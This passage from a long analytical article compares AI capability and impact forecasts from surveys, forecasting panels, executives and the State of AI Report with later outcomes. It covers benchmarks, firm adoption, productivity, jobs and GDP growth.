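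The dates below are when the combined forecast reached 50%. The dates for the 2022 and 2023 surveys come from Grace and colleagues. Those for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
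| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 survey also had a gap of more than sixty years. In 2023 AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations, so no individual need have believed that machines would master every task decades before they took over the jobs. Because the groups were random, the difference very probably comes from the questions or the way AI Impacts presented them, not from one group being more optimistic.

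An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether the respondents expect AI that is better than people at everything to go unused for several generations. Grace and colleagues are also surprised by the later dates for occupations, and suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

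The 50% dates also make the gap look larger than it is over the next few decades. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027, and of full automation by 2037, a gap of only ten years. The way AI Impacts combines the answers may partly explain the larger gap at 50%. It fits a curve to each person's probabilities and then averages the curves, so people who answer "never" can push the 50% date much later. If 30% of respondents thought machines would never manage some occupation, the average could not reach 50% until the others averaged about 71%. The gap would widen if more people answered "never" about occupations than about tasks.

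These answers count against the idea that researchers predict impact too early because they assume AI will soon do at work whatever it is capable of doing. Researchers who assumed that should have given similar dates for tasks and occupations. If some of them answered about adoption, the gap would suggest that they expect it to take decades, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor do. But neither date can be scored yet, and neither question was meant to be about adoption. Both questions also concern the last task or job to be automated, whereas the impact claims that proved too early were mostly about the first few years. A researcher who thinks AI won't replace surgeons until 2100 could still overestimate how many programmers will lose their jobs next year.

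### How much the choice of group matters

After the June 2023 results, Steinhardt compared the groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He ranked Metaculus users and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last. The XPT had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he judged its participants against the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, which had an extra year of information. The superforecasters had named scores for 2024 that they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus users put that chance at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the experts' equivalent scores, the chances were 15% and 30%. Steinhardt was ranking himself, and he would also have settled any ambiguity in the MATH question, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". But the experts also ranked above the superforecasters in the XPT's own later results.

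Some of the difference between those groups may be due to who had heard about Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH close to the deadline for the first stage of the XPT. In that stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they learned of Minerva's result in time.

His own record also suggests that a person or profession whose forecasts were late once will not always be late. In 2021 he expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters, whose forecasts were very late. A year later his forecasts were close to the results on both benchmarks, and slightly early on one. By then he had seen how wrong the earlier forecasts were, and had begun to estimate the next year's score from past trends and known improvements. He also revised his impression, based on informal conversations,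 that researchers would do worse than professional forecasters. He now thinks that experts forecast better when they write down probabilities and have some reward for accuracy. Experts who volunteer to do so may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

In the AI Impacts surveys, how a question was asked affected the answers more than the respondents' backgrounds did. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. But the combined 50% date was 17 years away when AI Impacts gave a probability and asked for the year, and 34 years away when it gave years and asked for probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also attributes the much larger gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations to wording.

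The choice of group therefore affects how late a benchmark forecast is, sometimes by a lot, but in 2021 and 2022 it rarely changed the direction of the error. People who had seen unreleased systems contributed little to any of the groups. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its respondents. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT, who had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did, wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's results that he had declined to answer the MMLU question.

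## Public claims and company expectations about impact

Participants in those contests and surveys answered questions that others had written. Company heads and commentators choose what to predict and how precisely to word it, and they rarely state a probability. The table lists eight of their better-known claims.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | November 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Early: radiologists are in short supply in 2026 |
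| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | End of 2020 | Early: Tesla first carried paying passengers in June 2025 |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | January 2023 | No AI will get As on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | Looks late: GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist and critic of the AI industry | August 2023 | Large revenue from generative AI might never come | None | Late, if he meant the next few years |
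| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Probably early |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | January 2025 | AI will probably be able to do the work of a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Early |
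| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |

Hinton forecast both AI's performance and its effect on the need for radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. A researcher could test that performance claim on a fixed set of scans, but his advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that reading scans was most of the job. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) lists radiologists' other work, such as planning treatment, talking to patients and taking legal responsibility. It also reports that in 2026 the American College of Radiology described workforce shortages as the profession's biggest challenge.

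Hinton was a university researcher who also worked part-time for Google, and he had little to gain from putting people off radiology. His mistake looks more like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, of treating performance on a test as if it were usefulness at work. Musk, by contrast, was speaking to investors, and ten days later Tesla announced that it would sell new shares and bonds. He stood to benefit if people believed his claim, though he may have believed it himself.

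Altman's claim is harder to grade because he said "may", as Amodei did in his twelve-month forecast, and did not say how many companies he meant. The best evidence is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Altman was therefore early if he meant companies in general, though he could reasonably claim to have been right if he meant only some software companies.

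Zuckerberg also acted on expectations similar to the view of AI engineers he gave on a podcast. Paul and Rozen report in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* that Meta laid off about 10% of its staff in May 2026 and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams working on AI. Zuckerberg told employees on 2 July that agent development over at least the past four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". When executives began planning the changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

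This is some evidence that Zuckerberg was sincere, because he was speaking at an internal meeting and a company that reorganises itself around a forecast loses money if the forecast is wrong. But Meta also wanted to save money to pay for data centres, so it might have cut jobs anyway. Zuckerberg also said that his top people had worried about adapting too slowly. If they thought moving late was much worse than moving early, they could have reorganised around a forecast they thought was probably wrong. He now expects larger benefits within three to six months of the meeting, between October 2026 and January 2027.

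### Why famous claims are not a sample

Six of the eight claims come from people who expected a lot from AI, and four of those six look early. This doesn't show how often such people are early, because nobody has counted all their dated claims. Writers who collect such claims usually choose dramatic ones. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), which includes Amodei's remark about code, describes its subject as "the boldest AI predictions". *Closing the AI Hype Gap* calls Hinton's remark a "typical blunder" without comparing it with any of his other forecasts.

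Failed predictions are also easier to remember than correct ones. People still quote Hinton because hospitals still need radiologists. If most radiologists had lost their jobs by 2021, his prediction would seem less notable now. Altman, Zuckerberg and Amodei also made overlapping claims within five months of one another. All three claims were largely about how quickly AI would learn to write software, so a single mistaken expectation could have produced all three failures.

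The wording of a claim also limits how it can be wrong. A claim that AI will do something by a certain date can err only by expecting it too soon, because people still count the forecast as correct if it happens a year early. Caplan bet that AI would not do something by a certain date. That kind of claim can err only by expecting it too late, as his seems to have done. When he made the bet, ChatGPT had just got a D on one of his exams.

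Suppose an executive gives her honest median date for the arrival of each of ten new uses of AI. On average, five will arrive after their dates, and critics will say she predicted those too early. The other five will arrive before their dates, some perhaps years before. A forecasting tournament would treat her median dates for those five as too late, but the public will count them as successes. All her recorded failures will therefore be dates that were too early, even though her forecasts have no bias. Company heads mostly say what AI will do and sceptics mostly say what it won't, so company heads would be recorded mostly as overestimating AI and sceptics as underestimating it, even if both groups forecast equally well.

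Sceptics can be as vague as company heads. In 2023 Marcus wrote that generative AI might be a dud, since the industry's revenue was reportedly only hundreds of millions of dollars. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had reached $30 billion, which is evidence against his claim if he meant the next few years. But he said only that the revenue might never come, and he acknowledged that it could grow a thousandfold, so his claim, like Altman's claim with "may", is hard to prove wrong.

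### What AI companies expected of their own business

Companies can check forecasts of their own revenue and users within months. At a conference in May 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for "a world of 10x growth per year" but had seen 80-fold growth, VentureBeat reports. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) makes the surprise look bigger than it was, because the figure is annualized. It is the growth Anthropic would see over a year if every quarter were like the first. Revenue had roughly tripled in the quarter, since tripling four times gives 81-fold growth.

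Tenfold growth over a year is about 1.78-fold growth per quarter. If Anthropic had started the year with $10 billion in annualized revenue, it would have reached $17.8 billion by the end of March under its plan and about $30 billion at the actual growth rate. Its revenue was therefore about 1.7 times as large as planned, not eight times. The extra growth still left Anthropic short of computing power, so it imposed strict usage limits and then rented the entire capacity of a data centre in Memphis from Musk's AI company, a competitor.

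Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code sooner than it did, while his company planned for less growth than it got. Both expectations involved the same technology, since Anthropic was selling a tool for writing code. The theory of incentives predicts this contrast when nobody will audit a public claim but the company will soon have to pay for its plan. But the contrast doesn't prove that Amodei believed one thing and said another. Anthropic has to commit to computing power in advance and could go bankrupt if it prepared for 80-fold growth and got only tenfold, so it might sensibly plan for less growth than it thinks likely.

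OpenAI, by contrast, fell short of its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that ChatGPT was still just short about seven months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which relies on unnamed people quoted by the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026. Managers sometimes set targets higher than they expect to reach, so missing one doesn't show that the company made a bad forecast.

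Anthropic's unexpectedly high sales and OpenAI's shortfall are also connected. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI missed its sales targets after Anthropic won coding and business customers. When customers move from one company to the other, both companies' forecasts can be wrong even though AI's effect on the economy has barely changed. Industry-wide revenue, which the AI Digest respondents underestimated, is a better measure of impact.

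### A forecaster who publishes every result

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, avoids some of the problems with famous claims. Each edition contains about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades all of them. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

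The review also scores the predictions made from 2018 to 2024 by subject. Industry predictions, which cover adoption, products and company behaviour, scored 75%, and research predictions scored 63%. With only ten industry predictions and 16 research predictions, this is weak evidence against the idea that effects outside the laboratory are harder to forecast. Adding the next year's results, from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, brings industry down to 68% and research up to 64%, which leaves almost no difference.

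The "industry" heading also includes predictions that aren't about impact, while some predictions under other headings are. One successful industry prediction was that someone would found a well-funded company to build general AI, which has little to do with how firms or workers use the technology. Under media, the review made two predictions about use by the public. It predicted that a game built around generative AI would become a hit, and that the most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch would be one that AI generated in real time. Another industry prediction was that a big retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through purchases by AI agents. These last three predictions were all misses, and each expected the change too soon.

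Benaich's misses also show how wording limits the errors a forecaster can make. In 22 of the 23, he predicted that something would happen and it did not happen in time. The exception was his prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. It more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. According to the review, most of the misses were due to timing. In 2023, for example, he predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did so in that time, but developers did later.

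The five predictions that little would change did much better, with four hits and one partial hit. One of them was that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. In 2019, the year of Musk's robotaxi claim, the review predicted that self-driving would remain largely in research and development and that no company would drive more than 15 million miles. Waymo drove 1.45 million, the most of the three companies the review checked. The review warns that predicting nothing unusual would score well but tell readers very little.

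An investor who grades his own predictions has an obvious reason to be generous. He publishes his reasons along with the grades, so readers can check them, and some of the grades are too generous. In 2021 he predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best score on a standard test, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). He counted this as a hit, but the model he cites failed both conditions, scoring 89.53% with about a fifth as many parameters. He also counted a prediction that AI would surpass human performance in rich game environments as a hit, on the grounds that two systems had made "progress in this direction".

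If both of those were misses, the 2018–2024 score for research would fall from 63% to 50%. Some industry predictions were also graded generously. The review predicted that a person with no coding ability would create an app or website that went viral, for example by reaching the top 100 in the App Store. It counted this as a hit because a website had 100,000 visitors overnight. Counting it as a miss would cut the industry score from 75% to 65%. The review also says that it never edits a prediction's wording after publication, but its scorecard notes that the 2024 edition widened a prediction about AI companies acquiring chip companies to include building them. The record is good enough to show that most misses were early, since that hardly depends on lenient grading, but not whether Benaich understands industry better than research.

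### What businesses expected to do

Businesses that might use AI have less reason to exaggerate than those that sell it. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. These forecasts come from people who know their own firm and gain no publicity from predicting early adoption.

Companies' expectations about AI use should be checked against answers to the same version of the survey question. Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has since asked about its use in any business function. A firm that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements might answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen's growth figures imply that about 9.6% of firms used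 AI in September 2025 under the old wording, compared with about 18% at the end of the year under the new one. Comparing expectations from the summer with use in December would make the expectations look far too low, but most of the rise came from the change in wording.

The table keeps the two versions apart.

| Time of forecast | Wording | Expected to use AI in six months | Used AI at that time |
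|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Old | 6.6% | About 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | Old | About 9% | About 9% |
| End of 2025 | New | 20% to 22% | Just over 21% |

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* reports the early 2024 forecast, and Allen's growth rates again imply the matching figure for actual use. The forecast was 0.9 percentage points too high, a large error given how few firms used AI at the time. The share using it was 5.4% in February 2024, and firms collectively expected it to rise by 1.2 points. It rose by about 0.3 points, so they expected about four times as much growth as occurred.

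Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that, between 2023 and 2026, AI adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to what they expected. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error at less than 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

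Highfill and Samuels interpret this as learning, though they say a longer record is needed to confirm it. The most recent result is too imprecise to show whether the forecast was too high or too low. For November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an expected share of 22%, slightly above the actual figure for the second quarter of 2026, while other reports of the same survey give 20% or 21%. Even finance and professional services, two of the industries that use AI most, expected less growth than they reported by that quarter. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also gives later forecasts, the last of which date from early May and can be checked in November 2026.

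A total can be accurate even when many of the individual answers are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 firms expect to be using AI in six months. If ten of them don't, and ten of the other 80 do, the total is exactly right although 20 firms were wrong. A firm's answer also partly reflects its own plans, which it can carry out. Forecasting AI's effect on the economy requires predicting what other firms will do, which is harder.

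Even so, these results count against the idea that everybody predicts impact too early. Over six months, businesses have erred in both directions, and some of their forecasts have been close. But they were forecasting adoption, which can happen long before AI changes what firms produce and doesn't guarantee the results they hoped for.

Highfill and Samuels compared firms' reasons for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. The firms had given these reasons in a 2019 Census Bureau survey. Productivity tended to grow faster in industries where firms wanted to offer a wider range of products. In industries where firms wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The comparison covers whole industries, so a few firms that succeeded in automating work would barely affect the results. The AI of 2016 could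 also do much less than today's.

### What executives expect AI to do to productivity and jobs

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives for longer-term forecasts. The executives estimated how much AI had changed productivity (sales per employee) and employment at their own firms over the past three years, and predicted how much it would change them over the next three.

| Average across the four countries | Past three years | Next three years |
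|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Employment | About zero | −0.7% |

The executives therefore expect AI to raise productivity nearly five times as much in the next three years as it did in the last three. American executives expect a gain of 2.3%, while German and Australian executives expect 0.9%. None of these forecasts can be checked until late 2028 or early 2029.

A minority of firms accounts for most of the 1.4% average productivity gain that executives expect. Executives chose from five ranges instead of giving a number, and 60% of them expected no effect. Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5%, and a gain of more than 5% as 7.5%. About 12% of firms chose the higher range, which contributes 0.9 percentage points to the average. If the gain at those firms turned out to be 10%, the average would be 0.3 points higher with the same survey answers. The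 average is therefore a rough estimate that depends mainly on how many firms expect a large gain.

Executives have also raised their forecasts over time. Between February and April 2025, when the British survey first included these questions, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, they expected a 1.9% rise in productivity and a 1.4% cut in employment, although 89% of British firms still reported no effect. They may have had good reasons, since the share of firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% and the tools had improved. But they could have been responding to public claims about agents.

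Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecasts partly because executives in these panels have predicted their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. That accuracy is reassuring about the executives' honesty and general knowledge of the business, but less so about their AI forecasts. An executive who forecasts next year's sales can look at existing orders and several years of past results, but no such record exists for a technology that most firms say has not yet changed their productivity. The AI forecasts also cover three years instead of one.

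The outcome will be hard to establish even after the three years have passed. Company accounts will show sales per employee, but that figure also depends on prices, demand and other investment. To say how much AI contributed, an executive must estimate what would have happened without it. If the same people make the forecast and later report the outcome, they may remember the effect as closer to their forecast than it was.

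These forecasts imply a much smaller effect on jobs than Amodei's statement about unemployment. A cut of 0.7% would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, and American executives expect a cut of 1.2% at their firms. The figures are not directly comparable, because Amodei allowed up to five years and the survey leaves out jobs at new firms. The executives were not paid to answer and were not promoting an AI product, but most of them use AI for less than five hours a week, so they may know less than Amodei about what it will soon be able to do.

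Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives reported that AI had already raised labour productivity and expected the gains to strengthen during 2026, particularly in finance and highly skilled services.

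## The same questions put to different groups

The executives in those surveys made forecasts about their own firms, and nobody put the same questions to superforecasters or machine-learning researchers. If the executives prove wrong, it will be hard to say whether another group would have done better. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking several groups the same question, with the same wording, deadline and background information. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from chance or from who is answering.

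This design shows immediately whether groups disagree, but not which of them is right. Groups that agree can also all be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters and domain experts both thought each of the four AI results was unlikely. Agreement still helps to test whether the errors arise because different people make the two kinds of forecast. If cautious people and enthusiasts give similar answers to an impact question, it hardly matters which of them an organiser asks.

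### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions roughly once a month. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. More than half of the computer scientists and about four fifths of the economists are professors. The panel answers both benchmark questions, such as when AI will master a set of mathematics problems, and impact questions, such as what share of working hours will involve AI.

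The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. If all four groups held identical views, about 20 would be significant by chance. Each group appears in three pairs and the same people answer many questions, so the comparisons are not independent, and the extra 12 may or may not reflect real differences. The institute found no sign that economists are generally sceptical of AI progress or that people in the industry expect more of it.

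With about 70 people in each group, though, a standard test would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time, and one of 0.5 about one time in six. Even differences of that size would be small compared with the disagreement within each profession. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. Another quarter gave a chance of 30% or less. A reporter who calls two economists will therefore probably hear different forecasts, just as if one of them were a computer scientist.

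Superforecasters differed from the experts more often. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

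Members of the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The public's median for driverless trips was 12%, higher than the superforecasters'. But in 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked experts in AI and robotics, and people outside the field, which occupations machines could take over within two decades, and the non-experts named more. They also expected machines to match human abilities decades sooner than the experts did. Walsh recruited his non-experts differently, so comparing the two surveys can't show how public opinion has changed, but together they are evidence against the claim that experts always expect more of AI than other people do.

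Superforecasters' caution has also varied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of the panel in April and May 2026. It repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, closing more than half of the gap between the groups. On two other questions in the survey, about long software tasks and human-level AI, the median superforecaster gave an earlier date than the median expert.

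### The distance from company heads

The panel's medians are much further from the public statements of AI company heads than the professions are from one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about superintelligence. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued, which implies about 4.5% fewer white-collar jobs than the trend. That is a substantial effect, but far too small to support Amodei's figure of 10% to 20% unemployment, or Musk's agreement with a social media user that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

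The gap is harder to measure for human-level AI. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The experts' conditional forecast, which assumes this happens, reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Because it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen, 2050 is earlier than the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

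Amodei has predicted AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. His wording sets a different standard from the institute's definition, which could explain some of the thirty years between the dates. That difference is unlikely to explain the gap in the job forecasts, because employment is measured the same way whoever makes the forecast.

The company heads didn't answer the panel's questions, so their employees are the closest substitute. Engineers at leading AI companies may have used unreleased models, as their chief executives have, but they gain nothing from exaggerating in a confidential survey. If their forecasts match those of economists, the chief executives probably aren't basing their public claims on inside information that convinces everyone who has it.

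The panel's industry group is weak evidence for that argument. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and employees who agree to fill in a monthly survey may be more moderate than their colleagues. Chief executives are also an unusual group, because people who founded an AI company or staked their careers on running one probably expected more from the technology than the people they later hired. They could therefore sincerely be much more optimistic than their staff. Only their confidential forecasts would show how much they exaggerate in public.

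### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prizewinning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every human software engineer. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. Readers of its announcement pointed out that it had instead asked the experts what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

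An expected vote share differs from a probability of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% or higher chance of winning. Similarly, suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid AI progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if that happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she expects is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. That is almost the same as the average expert's answer, although she thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely as the original report suggested.

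Another, smaller problem was that a scenario can be the best match of the three without most of its details coming true, so even a correct probability of "best match" would overstate the chance of the scenario as described. The institute accepted the criticism and revised its report and announcement in November 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

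Asking about votes made sense, because no statistic could decide which of three long descriptions is closest to the truth. But the answer depends on who is on the panel in 2030 and how they interpret the descriptions, as well as on how AI develops. The question is therefore a poor way to compare the accuracy of different groups, especially if one group is better at predicting what panelists think.

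### The panel's forecasts so far

The clearest results come from benchmark questions, where most forecasters seem to have expected progress later than it came. In the first surveys, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public predicted that AI systems would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and saturating it means solving almost all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). The panel's question covered the whole benchmark, so it may take longer to resolve formally, but most experts seem to have been wrong by several years.

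The error on LiveCodeBench Pro appeared even sooner. The panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in this competitive programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, the median expert's prediction for the end of 2030.

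A reader commented that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. The experts expected the best model to solve about two problems, and it solved five. Luck matters on so short a test, since a model that could solve 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was still late, because the question resolves on the score and not on the model's underlying ability, but the five-year error makes the surprise look larger than it was.

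The third benchmark question was about the time horizon that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians.

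| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when the horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's end-of-year forecast was already too low, and the other two groups' forecasts were only about 20 minutes higher, with more than seven months to go. The forecasts of when the horizon will reach eight hours also look late. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would pass eight hours around autumn 2027, before any of the three medians.

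All three groups made the same kind of error on this question, which suggests that choosing different forecasters would not have helped much. The superforecasters were closest, although in the 2022 tournament they had given every AI result a lower probability than the experts did. Some people may have answered after METR's announcement, so the groups may not have had quite the same information.

The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, which maintains the pool of superforecasters, objected that the institute's short account made superforecasters seem more bullish about this than the full report did. Superforecasters and Good Judgment both have a stake in the answer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity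 with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. This means the institute could not distinguish their scores statistically, not that AI had beaten them. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

### Why the early results favour one kind of error

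These results do not mean that the panel's forecasts are late in general. Many of its questions are about whether AI will reach some level by 2030. If AI reaches it in 2026, we know then that the forecasts were late, but if AI is not going to reach it by 2030, nobody can be sure until then that they were early. So for several years, most of the errors that come to light on such questions will be late forecasts.

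This affects impact questions more, because most of them are about gradual changes. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American rideshare trips in the last quarter of 2024. To reach 20% by the end of 2030, their share would have to grow 74-fold, doubling about every 12 months for six years. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% would require a doubling about every 15 months. If growth slows in 2029, a forecast that seemed reasonable in 2027 could still prove too early.

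The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. The public expected 10%. To reach the experts' figure, the share would have to grow by about 27% a year, which is much slower than the growth required for driverless cars.

Some impact questions will resolve sooner. In the survey at the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have at most a year's experience. The median expert expected the share to stay near its low level of 7% in 2026 and for many years after. Scoring the 2026 forecasts will give some evidence about how accurate impact forecasts are, but one outcome at 15 companies cannot show which profession understands the economy best.

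### Economists and AI experts on growth and jobs

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared economists' forecasts of AI and the economy with those of other groups. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of their results group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

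Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, since regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business might delay its use. Respondents then forecast economic growth and other measures, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one.

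Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance on average. AI experts gave it 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and of labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. "If rapid" means that AI has made rapid progress by 2030.

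| Group | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2025–2029 if rapid | Growth 2045–2049 if rapid | Participation 2050 | Participation 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
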